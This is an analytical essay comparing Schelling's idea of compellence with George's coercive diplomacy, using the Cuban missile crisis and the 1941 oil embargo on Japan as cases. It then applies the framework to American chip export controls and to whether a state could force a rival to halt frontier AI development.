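# Compellence, deterrence and coercive diplomacy: Schelling, George and the question of forcing a rival to halt AI development

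## How Schelling and George defined their terms

Coercion, in the study of international politics, means influencing an opponent's choice by threatening harm that the opponent can avoid by complying. Deterrence is the use of coercion to keep a rival from starting something. Governments also use coercion to make a rival act, for example by withdrawing from a territory, releasing prisoners or ending a weapons programme. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) called this second use compellence. The political scientist Alexander George (1920–2006) disliked that word and wrote of coercive diplomacy, by which he meant something narrower. Both men had the crises of the Cold War in mind, but the problem arises wherever one state wants another to give up something it values. One current question is whether a state could make a rival halt or slow its work on frontier AI (the most capable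 general-purpose AI systems at a given time) by cutting off its supply of computer chips or by threatening sabotage.

Biddle (2020) recounts in *Coercion Theory* that Schelling wrote when debates over nuclear weapons dominated strategic thinking. In earlier great wars, an army usually had to win before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. Nuclear weapons made that harm possible without winning first, and neither side could win a war between nuclear powers in any meaningful sense. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) therefore asked what military power could achieve without being used, and treated the ability to hurt as a kind of bargaining power. He used the reasoning of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and drew examples from traffic and raising children as readily as from wars.

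George studied coercion through historical cases. He spent twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, before he moved to Stanford in 1968, according to Stanford Magazine. In 1962 President Kennedy got Soviet missiles out of Cuba through threats and bargaining, and some officials concluded that success in such a crisis was largely a matter of nerve. In 1965 President Johnson tried to coerce North Vietnam with air power, which backfired. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons (1971) tried to identify the conditions that separated the two cases. George complained there that theorists of coercion had relied on game theory and used history only for occasional illustrations. Richard Goodwin, a former adviser to both presidents, had gone further in a review of *Arms and Influence*, doubting that a systematic theory of the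 subject was possible. George disagreed, but thought Goodwin was mostly right about the dangers of generalising from one crisis to the next.

### Threats and forcible action

A state can take or keep some things by strength alone. It can occupy a town or wreck a factory without the opponent's agreement. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling calls this brute force, or forcible action, and separates it from coercion, which works only through a decision by the opponent. He points out that forcible action works against weeds and floods as well as armies. A threat needs someone with something to lose, and it needs room for a bargain, meaning that the target (the state that receives the threat) must lose less by doing what the coercer (the state that makes the threat) wants than by suffering the threatened harm.

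Schelling writes that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." Ohnishi (2019), in *Compellence and Coercive Diplomacy*, gives the example of a country with weapons of mass destruction. An attacker can destroy the weapons, but ending the programme that makes them requires the country's government to decide to give up.

Forcible action that directly prevents an outcome can be called denial. Scholars also speak of coercion "by denial", in which a state threatens to make an opponent's action fail, hoping that the opponent will therefore drop it. Ohnishi notes that the two overlap, since pressure of this sort, if sustained, eventually removes the opponent's ability to continue. But unlike coercion by denial, denial in the first sense can succeed even if the opponent never gives in.

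The same bomb can be used for brute force or for coercion. Schelling says the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument, and can depend on whose decision one looks at. The German bombing of London in 1940 gave ordinary Londoners a reason to flee, but a few casualties were not going to frighten Churchill's government into giving in. For the government, the raids were a drain on transport and working hours. A useful test is whether the attacker is counting on the damage itself or on the victim's wish to avoid more of it.

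### Who has to move first

Deterrence and compellence are both forms of coercion. In his next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling writes that the distinction between them "is in the timing and in the initiative", and he explains it with an example of two cars.

In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road to block another driver has made a deterrent threat. He has nothing more to do, and a crash will happen only if the other driver chooses to keep coming. If the other driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, he is making a compellent threat. This threat is weak because he can still choose to stop, so the parked driver can wait for him to brake. To make it credible, he has to go so fast that he can no longer stop in time, while the parked driver can still pull away. Schelling adds that even this may fail if a car takes longer to start than to stop.

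A state that deters lays a minefield or announces a commitment and then waits, indefinitely if all goes well. A state that compels usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side complies, so it must choose pressure that it can itself bear in the meantime. It also has to consider timing, because a demand to leave raises the question of when, whereas a threat against crossing a line needs no deadline. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence for these and other reasons, which the Cuban missile crisis illustrates well.

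Schelling coined the word "compellence" because he had trouble finding an existing one that fit. "Coercion" already covered deterrence, "intimidation" did not refer to any particular behavior, and the adjective for "compulsion" is "compulsive", which has a different meaning. In a 2008 preface he wrote that "compellence" was "almost, but not quite" part of the strategic vocabulary.

Ohnishi arranges Schelling's categories in a grid. A state that wants to change the status quo can use force, which is offence, or threats, which is compellence. A state that wants to preserve it can use force, which is defence, or threats, which is deterrence. The grid is useful, but it obscures a difficulty that Schelling saw, which is that it's hard to say what the status quo is when the opponent is halfway through doing something.

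Schelling wrote that a threat meant to deter an opponent from continuing what it already does, such as flying over one's territory or holding one's prisoners, has "some of the character of a compellent threat". The demand sounds like deterrence because the coercer asks only that the opponent not do something. Its timing is closer to compellence because the opponent has to change its behavior, the question of "by when" arises, and the coercer may have to begin the punishment rather than only threaten it. The question of "how much" may also arise, depending on the activity. Schelling thought the answer was obviously "none at all" for flights by U-2 spy planes, but for support to insurgents even that answer was unclear, because the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe or attribute to anyone.

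A demand that a rival halt its AI development belongs in this border region, since the development is already under way. It also looks more like the support to insurgents than like the spy flights. AI development includes research, building data centres and running the long computations that train new models, and outsiders can see only part of it.

Schelling warned against drawing too sharp a contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence. A defender whose warnings have failed may start to resist, hoping to show that the losses from conquest will outweigh the gains. This is still deterrence, though it is not passive. Once an engagement starts, Schelling wrote, the difference between deterrence and compellence "may disappear". If two armies are fighting over a province, the side that used to own it and the side that covets it may use much the same methods, and each may be trying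 to compel the other. The original owner perhaps keeps one advantage, because the old boundary makes its demand clear to everyone.

### George's narrower term

George agreed with Schelling about deterrence but disagreed with him about other threats. In the second edition of the 1971 book, George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), he restricts coercive diplomacy to defensive uses of threats, meaning "efforts to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action". The coercer is responding to an opponent that has already moved to change the status quo in its own favor. Threats that make a victim give up something of value are offensive, and George calls them blackmail. The earlier edition compares them to the threats of a robber who persuades his victim to hand over his money peacefully.

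George gives two reasons for avoiding Schelling's word, which he spells "compellance". It does not distinguish between a state that uses threats to take something and one that uses them to resist. It also suggests exclusive or heavy reliance on threats, while George wanted a term for a more flexible diplomacy, in which a government may also argue, compromise and offer inducements (things of value given in return for compliance). George and his colleagues had already insisted in 1971 that a threat too weak to succeed alone may work when combined with an inducement, and that the inducement may have to be a genuine concession rather than a minor one that only saves face.

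The definition also limits how much force a state can use before its policy no longer counts as coercive diplomacy. George and Simons allow only an "exemplary" use, just enough to show resolve and make the threat of more force believable. Their smallest example is Kennedy's order in April 1961 that American "civilian advisers" in Laos put on their uniforms. Full-scale war means that coercive diplomacy has failed or that the government has given it up. Ohnishi, however, cites research that treats the strategic bombing campaigns of the Second World War and Vietnam as attempts at compellence, so scholars can disagree about whether the same war involved coercion.

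George sorted demands by how much they ask:

- **Type A** asks the opponent to stop short of its goal.
- **Type B** asks it to undo what it has already done.
- **Type C** asks for a change in its government, as a way of ending its hostile behavior.

The difficulty generally rises down the list. The 1971 edition had only the demands to stop and to undo, and George and colleagues conceded there that a demand to stop is close to deterrence. In the Laos crisis of 1961, for example, Kennedy asked only that the advancing forces halt, which could be called either deterrence or coercive diplomacy. They preferred to keep "deterrence" for acts that nobody has yet begun. George therefore chooses to count the demand to stop, Schelling's borderline case, as coercive diplomacy, at the easy end. Type C, the demand for a new government, was added later. George and Simons admit that it stretches the concept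 to its outer limits, because it blurs the line between defensive and offensive threats on which the definition rests.

A demand of any type can come in several forms. The starkest is the ultimatum, which has three parts: a specific demand, a time limit, and a credible and strong threat of punishment for refusal. In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer leaves one or more of these parts unspoken. It may set no date, for instance, but visibly assemble an invasion force that makes the deadline clear. In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer warns at the outset that it will raise the pressure step by step, and then does so, without setting an urgent deadline or threatening one decisive blow. In the try-and-see approach, the coercer makes its demand, takes a single step, and waits to see whether that was enough before deciding on another. George's contemporary example was American policy in Bosnia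 in early 1993, when the Clinton administration made demands of the warring parties and backed them by alluding to air strikes and tougher sanctions.

The ultimatum is in theory the strongest of these forms, but George and Simons deny that the form alone decides the outcome. Governments also shift from one form to another during a crisis, sometimes without meaning to.

Schelling's and George's terms are easiest to compare by applying them to one hypothetical dispute, in which a state threatens its neighbor with a trade embargo over a large AI data centre. The state might make any of four demands.

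| Demand | Schelling's term | George's term |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start building it. | Deterrence | Deterrence |
| Stop construction where it stands. | Compellence, bordering on deterrence | Coercive diplomacy, type A |
| Take down what you have built. | Compellence | Coercive diplomacy, type B |
| Hand over the chips inside to us. | Compellence | Blackmail |

To fill in Schelling's column, we need to know only what the neighbor is doing and what it would have to do next. George's also requires a judgement, because the demands to stop construction and to take the building down count as coercive diplomacy only if the data centre is an encroachment that the threatening state is answering. If the neighbor was building on its own land, as it had a right to do, the demand to take the building down looks much more like blackmail.

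### The trouble with "defensive"

Levy (2008), a political scientist whom George had brought to Stanford as a visitor, objects on this point in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, an otherwise admiring essay. He accepts that it is useful to separate attempts to change the status quo from attempts to preserve it. But he doubts the value of calling the first offensive and the second defensive, since the parties will certainly disagree about which is which, and so will some analysts.

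Levy prefers to ask what each side regards as its normal position. He draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and take greater risks to avoid them. A state that has recently lost territory usually still thinks of it as its own, so it will see a demand not to take the land back as a demand to accept a loss, whatever outsiders consider the status quo. Levy expects coercion to work less well against a target that sees the demand this way.

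He also argues that George's theory describes aggressors just as well as defenders. Between the Rhineland crisis of 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939, Hitler made a series of demands on his neighbors, each backed by an open or tacit ultimatum. Each demand was specific and small enough to weaken the will to resist it, and he promised that some would be his last. He even made concessions when Britain threatened war over the rest of Czechoslovakia. His approach worked for some years and, apart from its purpose, largely fits George's description of coercive diplomacy.

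Levy seems right about the label, but more of George's distinction survives without it than one might expect. Levy himself says that an aggressor will usually have a harder time, because its victim faces a real loss and so has more reason to resist, and because international opinion tends to side with the victim. Defensive and offensive threats therefore differ in how likely they are to work, and one can distinguish them on that basis without deciding who is in the right.

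George's complaint that "compellance" means reliance on threats alone is weaker when applied to Schelling. "Any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances," Schelling wrote. An assurance is a stated or implied promise that the harm will not come, or will end, if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only if the target can avoid being shot by stopping. Schelling gave the example of libraries that offer forgiveness to get overdue books back, and he remarked that a promised reward has to be as credible as a threatened penalty. He also used the phrase "coercive diplomacy" himself, for coercion based on the power to hurt, including raids on Comanche villages, which George is unlikely to have called defensive.

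Part of the disagreement between Schelling and George is one of emphasis. The rest concerns the difference between assurances and inducements. An assurance offers the target only relief from a harm the coercer has threatened, while an inducement gives the target something it did not have before. George gave inducements a far larger place than Schelling did. Even assurances are hard to provide. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat severe and believable also make the target doubt that giving in will end the harm.

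## The Cuban missile crisis and why compelling is harder than deterring

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the American government had warned it not to. American leaders found out before the sites were ready. On October 22 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a "quarantine", and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Schelling saw this as a case in which deterrence failed and compellence had to take its place.

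In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling suggests that some part of the original warning was unclear or hard to believe. The warning did not make an American response automatic if the Soviets crossed the line. Once the missiles were in Cuba, the Soviets could leave them there, and Kennedy had to make the next move. He could not count on more words to persuade Moscow, and an attack on a well-defended island would have been abrupt and hard to undo.

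The blockade offered a way around this. Once the American ships were in position they could wait, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its freighters whether to risk a collision. Moscow could still reach the freighters by radio. Schelling notes that the blockade would otherwise only have been preparation for a fight. The American navy could physically have let the freighters through, but after Kennedy's public announcement that was almost unthinkable. In terms of Schelling's two cars, Kennedy had become the driver parked across the road. Schelling put this down partly to "good fortune", and a coercer who needs such a move will not always find one.

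Schelling's account explains why the freighters turned back better than it explains why the missiles were removed. Ships could turn back while crews on the island kept working, and Schelling concedes that the blockade could not remove the missiles by itself. Kennedy also needed Khrushchev to expect something worse. George and Simons point to the build-up of American combat forces in the southern states and the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane, which evidently convinced Khrushchev that stronger military action might be close. The blockade let Kennedy act first without starting a war, but he still had to decide when the missiles must go, what would count as compliance and what Moscow could expect afterwards.

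### Deadlines, demands and promises

Schelling argued that a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Threatening to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month would have been no use, because the bombing would have come before the deadline. Pressure also works only while the coercer can bear it and the target still has something left to save.

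The demand to remove the missiles suited a fast-moving crisis because the Soviets could meet it quickly. Some demands take much longer to meet, and a promise never to resume an activity has no end date. Schelling thought that in such cases the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to restart the pressure. He cited the British officer Lord Portal, whose terms for ending the bombing of rebellious Arab villages included literal hostages. A demand to halt AI development would also require compliance over a long period.

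Schelling probably overstated the need for a fixed date. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, though some imply one. Leaders often prefer to keep their options open.

The demand must also specify how much is enough. A target told to "go back" needs to know how far. In Cuba this was clear, the Soviets could comply, and the United States had a reasonable idea of how to check that they had. The American bombing of North Vietnam from early 1965 was a harder case. President Johnson wanted the North to stop supporting the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Schelling doubted that Washington knew which kinds of support mattered most or how far the North's government in Hanoi controlled the insurgents, and Hanoi may not have known either.

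The United States may therefore have been demanding a result, a weaker insurgency, without specifying the acts that would produce it. Schelling compares this to a father who demands better grades. The target may try and fail, or succeed without trying, and either way the two sides can argue about whether it complied. A demand that a rival "slow down" its AI progress would invite the same argument. George and Simons add that the Johnson administration was addressing several audiences at once, which left its demands on Hanoi unclear.

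Even a clear demand fails if the target expects another one to follow. A state that deters confirms its assurance every day that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots. A state that compels has to promise not to demand a second mile once the target has retreated one, and it can offer little proof in advance beyond a record of keeping its word. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that powerful states have more need of a reputation for restraint, because power itself makes their promises less believable. The paper supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China. Members of the public are an imperfect stand-in for a government under threat, but the paper describes the same difficulty that Schelling saw.

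### What it costs to give in

A government that heeds a deterrent threat can usually deny having done so. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island off its coast held by the rival government on Taiwan. Complying with a compellent threat is far more visible. The Soviets could not claim that they had been about to remove their missiles anyway. Similarly, Schelling writes that the United States might have left its base at Guantánamo in Cuba without embarrassment if a change in the weather had dried up the water supply, but could not do so after Fidel Castro had turned off the water.

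Kennedy probably wanted the Soviet retreat to be conspicuous, to show Moscow the risks of such ventures. Johnson had more reason to want quiet compliance. The bombing gave Hanoi a stronger reason to reduce its support for the Vietcong, but it also made any reduction look like surrender. Journalists criticised Johnson for failing to spell out his aims. Schelling replied that vague demands, though harder to understand, can be less embarrassing to meet. If European journalists knew exactly what Johnson wanted, they would also notice when Hanoi complied. A precise demand made in private avoids both problems, provided that the coercer can do without a public victory.

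The people who must decide to yield may have the most to lose by yielding. Schelling thought Hitler could not be coerced, though some of his generals could, and he observed that Japan surrendered in 1945 as much because authority shifted within its government as because leaders changed their minds. Compellence may not succeed until such a shift occurs, however much pain it causes.

Giving in can hurt a state even after the crisis is over. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that compellent threats often fail, although states usually make them against much weaker opponents, because targets resist to protect their reputations and discourage later demands. A coercer that recognises the harm to a target's reputation can compensate for it by asking for less or offering a side payment, but strong coercers tend to underestimate that harm and offer too little.

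Sechser's main illustration, which he describes further in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, is the Soviet campaign against Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border farther from Leningrad. His negotiators pointed at a map and asked whether the Finns might give up this island or that one. The Finns saw that the Soviets were testing how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded in November. It eventually took more territory than it had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

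Levy also uses prospect theory to explain why compellence is harder. A state that heeds a deterrent threat only forgoes a gain, while a state that heeds a compellent threat has to accept a loss. This effect may have been weak in Cuba, because the missiles had been there only a short time and Moscow may not yet have seen removing them as giving up something it securely held.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a project is worth 100 to the target. The coercer threatens damage of 400, and the target sees a 0.3 probability that the threat will be carried out, so its expected loss from defiance is 120. If the target has not yet begun the project, it loses only the 100 it would have gained by going ahead, and the threat deters it. If the project is already under way, stopping means losing the same 100, plus 15 in reputation and 20 from the further demands it expects the coercer to make. The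 total loss from complying is now 135, which is more than 120, so the same threat fails.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Expected cost of defying | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project not yet begun | 100 | 120 | Comply |
| Project under way | 135 | 120 | Defy |
| Under way; target believes there will be no further demands | 115 | 120 | Comply |
| Under way; compliance stays secret and costs no reputation | 120 | 120 | Either |

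To succeed by threats alone in the second row, the coercer would have to raise the probability above about 0.34. It could also leave the threat unchanged and offer an inducement worth more than 15. The example assumes that the target finds both threats equally believable, which favors compellence. Schelling's point about who must move first suggests that the compellent threat will often be less believable.

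The gap would be wider under prospect theory. If losses hurt twice as much as equal gains please, the 120 in the first row becomes 240 while the forgone gain stays at 100, so deterrence gets easier. When the project is already under way, both columns double and their order stays the same. But the target is now choosing between a certain loss and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of no harm, and people facing that choice tend to gamble.

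### What Kennedy gave in return

George thought Kennedy's success depended on concessions as well as threats. George and Simons write that Kennedy offered "substantial carrots" and limited his demand to the missiles, leaving aside Castro's rule and Soviet influence in Cuba. Kennedy did not discuss concessions until he had convinced Khrushchev of his resolve. According to Levy, George approved of this sequence and strongly implied that diplomacy without threats would have been more likely to end in risky military action.

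The most important concession was the removal of American missiles from Turkey after the crisis. In 1966 Schelling mentioned a widespread suspicion that the removal had been part of a bargain, as an example of how easily any withdrawal comes to look like compliance. In another note he wrote that the Soviets had tried to link the Turkish missiles with the Cuban ones, but that the connection was not persuasive enough for them to rely on if the conflict spread to Turkey.

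The suspicion turned out to be right. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and delivered what Sechser calls the most explicit American threat of the crisis. At the same meeting he told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. George was among the first to argue that President Kennedy was willing to make substantial concessions, and Levy notes that documents released later, including those that Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published in 1997, confirmed this.

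Sechser uses Kennedy's demand as an example of an ultimatum that left little room for a counteroffer, with total compliance or war as the only options. That describes what the public saw, but Kennedy's private offer on the Turkish missiles made compliance easier to accept, much as an inducement would in the example above. Keeping the offer secret spared Kennedy a visible concession, but it also meant that Khrushchev could not point to the Turkish missiles to make his own retreat look less like a defeat. One case cannot show how much the offer contributed. Still, Kennedy did not rely on the public ultimatum alone, and a government that did so would not be following his example.

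### How often compellent threats work

Sechser collected 210 compellent threats made between the end of the First World War and 2001. He counted a case only if a state explicitly demanded that another state change the status quo in some material way and backed the demand with a threat of military force. He left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, and demands that a state accept what another had already seized. By these criteria, Kennedy's demand counts but the Soviet deployment does not, because Moscow demanded nothing and was trying to present the United States with a fait accompli.

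The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser recorded separately whether a coercer later got what it demanded by force. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, although the United States and its allies later drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. His data do not directly cover trade embargoes that carry no military threat.

Some of Sechser's results fit the argument about reputation. Coercers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded 36 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for those that spent less. Nuclear-armed states won full compliance from non-nuclear ones in only 6 of 33 cases. These simple comparisons do not prove that strength is a handicap, because strong states may ask for more, as Sechser argues in his bargaining model.

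Sechser cites two studies of deterrent threats made to protect another state. Paul Huth found a success rate of about 59 per cent, and Vesna Danilovic, who looked only at great powers, found 50 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 41.4 per cent for compellent threats, as Schelling would have expected. Sechser calls the comparison tentative and says that surprisingly little research supports the widespread belief that compelling is harder than deterring. An earlier study by Walter Petersen found that deterrent threats worked more often, but it counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat, including wars that began without any demand.

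Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that deterrence often works before any crisis begins. A government that expects strong resistance usually doesn't start a crisis, so its restraint never appears in a dataset. Governments that go ahead anyway tend to badly want what is at stake, so a further threat is less likely to stop them. Studies of threats made during crises therefore mostly cover cases in which deterrence has already failed once, and they probably understate how well it works overall.

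It would be just as wrong to count every peaceful border as a success for deterrence, since many states never meant to attack. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the crises that did occur. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the same material, accepted only ten cases as tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes. By their count, deterrence works at most 20 per cent of the time, and compellence looks easier.

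Selection also affects the figures for compellence, and in more than one direction. Coercers rarely make demands they think hopeless, which raises the success rate, but some targets give way before anyone threatens them, which lowers it. In Sechser's bargaining model, coercers ask for less when they think a target is determined to resist, so threats against determined targets may succeed more often than threats against weak-willed ones. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that when both sides could have avoided a crisis, those that remain in it are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner beforehand and the outcome depends on how they signal during the crisis.

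The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical rate for compellence at only 35 per cent. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, Sechser disputes her classification of three of the eleven American Cold War threats she examined. Reclassifying those three as failures cuts the success rate from 55 to 27 per cent. One of them is the 1972 bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong, after which North Vietnam signed an agreement virtually identical to one it had accepted three months earlier.

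Schelling's claim assumes the same threat, target and stakes, and none of these studies holds all three constant. The reasons behind the claim support it better than the success rates do. Cuba comes unusually close to a direct comparison, because the United States first tried to keep the missiles out and then tried to get them removed. The deterrent threat failed and the compellent one worked. But a successful warning would have required almost nothing of Kennedy, while getting the missiles out took the secret promise about Turkey and a confrontation that could have ended in nuclear war.

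## Supply cut-offs against Japan in 1941 and against China's AI industry

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought about 80 per cent of its imported oil from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. In July Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States then cut off oil exports to Japan. George and Simons treat the embargo as a tacit ultimatum, because it put Japan under urgent pressure to meet an American demand that it leave China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

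Washington set no deadline, but Japan effectively had one because its fuel stocks were limited. BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* puts them at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and far less if Japan expanded the war. During talks, Japan was using up oil it would need if they failed, so a government that thought war likely had reason to start it early. Tokyo decided to fight by early December unless the Americans softened their terms. It planned to attack the Dutch East Indies and American bases in the Philippines and Hawaii.

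George and Simons blame the size of the demand above all. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and give up its hope of dominating the region, but offered only a modest inducement. Japan's leaders found the demand humiliating and preferred a war they knew was very risky. In late November the Roosevelt administration considered a temporary arrangement with Japan, then restated its "fundamental principles of peace" instead. George and Simons wonder how Japan's civilian leaders would have responded to the milder offer, though Britain and China would have opposed it and Tokyo had limited control over its generals. They also concede that the two countries' ambitions may have made war inevitable, in which case the embargo affected only when and how the war began.

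Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a total embargo. He had held off because he expected Japan to respond by seizing the Dutch oilfields. In George and Simons's account, Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson imposed the embargo by refusing to license Japan's purchases, contrary to a decision that Roosevelt had communicated only loosely. Acheson argued that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but that prospect did not stop it from attacking. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* adds that Roosevelt let the embargo stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and continued a policy that went back to the years after the First World War.

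### The risks of an ultimatum

Drawing on this and other cases, George and Simons list four ways in which an ultimatum can go wrong:

- The target thinks it is a bluff and refuses, so the coercer has to decide whether to carry out the threat.
- The target refuses because giving in would be humiliating or politically ruinous, which leaves the coercer with the same decision.
- The target believes the threat and starts a war itself.
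- The target accepts in part or in vague terms, hoping that the coercer will settle for less.

American officials worried about several of these in the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when the United Nations gave Iraq until January 15 to leave Kuwait. At first they feared that Saddam Hussein would dismiss the threat of war as a bluff. As the date approached, their "nightmare scenario" was a partial withdrawal, which could have weakened the pressure on Iraq while letting Saddam keep some of his gains. Saddam refused outright, and George and Simons think he probably found compliance too humiliating.

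An obvious response to a demand to halt AI development would be to accept it only partially or vaguely. A government could close one well-known data centre and continue development elsewhere.

### Seven American attempts

George and Simons compare seven cases in which the United States tried coercive diplomacy.

| Case | American demand | Ultimatum, open or tacit? | Inducement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
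| Japan, 1941 | Leave China | Yes | Modest | Failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | Stop the communist advance | Yes | Substantial | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Remove the missiles | Yes | Substantial | Success |
| Vietnam, 1965 | Stop supporting the insurgency | No | A public offer in April | Failure |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Change the government | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | Stop supporting terrorism | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
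| Persian Gulf, 1990–91 | Leave Kuwait | Yes | Little or none | Failure |

Libya is an ambiguous case because nobody could tell how much influence it had over terrorist groups, or how long American air strikes restrained it. In Nicaragua, Central American leaders worked out their own settlement, so the American contribution is hard to isolate.

George and Simons single out four of the conditions that favor success. Three are beliefs held by the target: that the coercer cares more about the dispute than the target does (an asymmetry of motivation), that the target must respond urgently, and that defiance will bring an escalation it cannot accept. The fourth is clear settlement terms. Laos and Cuba met all four, and no other case clearly met more than one.

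A coercer can influence some of these conditions. It can improve the balance of motivation by demanding only what it needs and offering something in return, as Kennedy did in both crises. Clear terms also ease the target's fear of further demands. But George and Simons conclude that skill can only exploit conditions already latent in a situation.

This is thin evidence for a general rule. All seven coercers were American governments, and both successes came under one president, who was dealing largely with one Soviet leader. Urgency, as George and Simons define it, arises only with an ultimatum, so only four of the cases could have met all four conditions. If two of those four had met them at random, they would have been the two successes one time in six. George and Simons also chose the conditions after they knew the results, which makes a match easier to find. Beliefs are also hard to judge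 in hindsight, because it is easy to assume that a government that gave in was afraid.

George and Simons therefore do not claim that the conditions are necessary or sufficient, and they doubt that success requires an ultimatum. The four ultimatums do support the narrower point that urgency can push leaders towards war if they see no acceptable way to comply. Japan's leaders felt great urgency and saw no such way. In Laos and Cuba, the demands were limited, and the other side got something substantial for meeting them.

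### What the chip controls ask of China

The United States began its main restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), American officials meant to cut off the chips that power China's military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its wider economy. Washington has since expanded the controls, though it has also loosened some. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that these sales carry a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume.

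Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the threshold. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

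One provision of the rule is an ultimatum to data-centre operators. Those that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions." The rule makes no such demand of the Chinese government. The announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. It mentions nothing that Beijing could do to have those restrictions lifted. The licence conditions that the government published in the Federal Register in January likewise cover what sellers and buyers must do, such as screen remote users and have an independent laboratory test each shipment.

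The controls are therefore best understood as denial, since they can hold back Chinese AI even if Beijing never changes its policy. If Washington has a tacit demand in mind, Beijing has to guess what it is. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the new rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), but it is not coercion of China in Schelling's sense, because the harm does not depend on whether China does something it has been told to do.

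Denial can still slow a rival. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually goes six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the rule.

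Moonshot's estimate is a forecast about a complete cut-off, and other things besides the chip rule are also slowing Chinese labs. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is late with its next flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI has released an upgrade of a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. Chinese labs are adapting to the shortage, and nothing in these reports suggests that their government has become more willing to accept limits on AI.

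Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, thinks that denial could eventually produce an agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He puts China eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks much tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He expects that if China were that far behind, it would accept an agreement on AI safety in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear that the United States would detect and punish violations.

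McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, which would rule out the most obvious inducement. He reasons that relaxing them would let China catch up while Washington hoped China was acting in good faith. The objection is serious, but his own plan also depends on an uncertain prediction, since Japan chose to gamble in 1941 when its position was steadily worsening.

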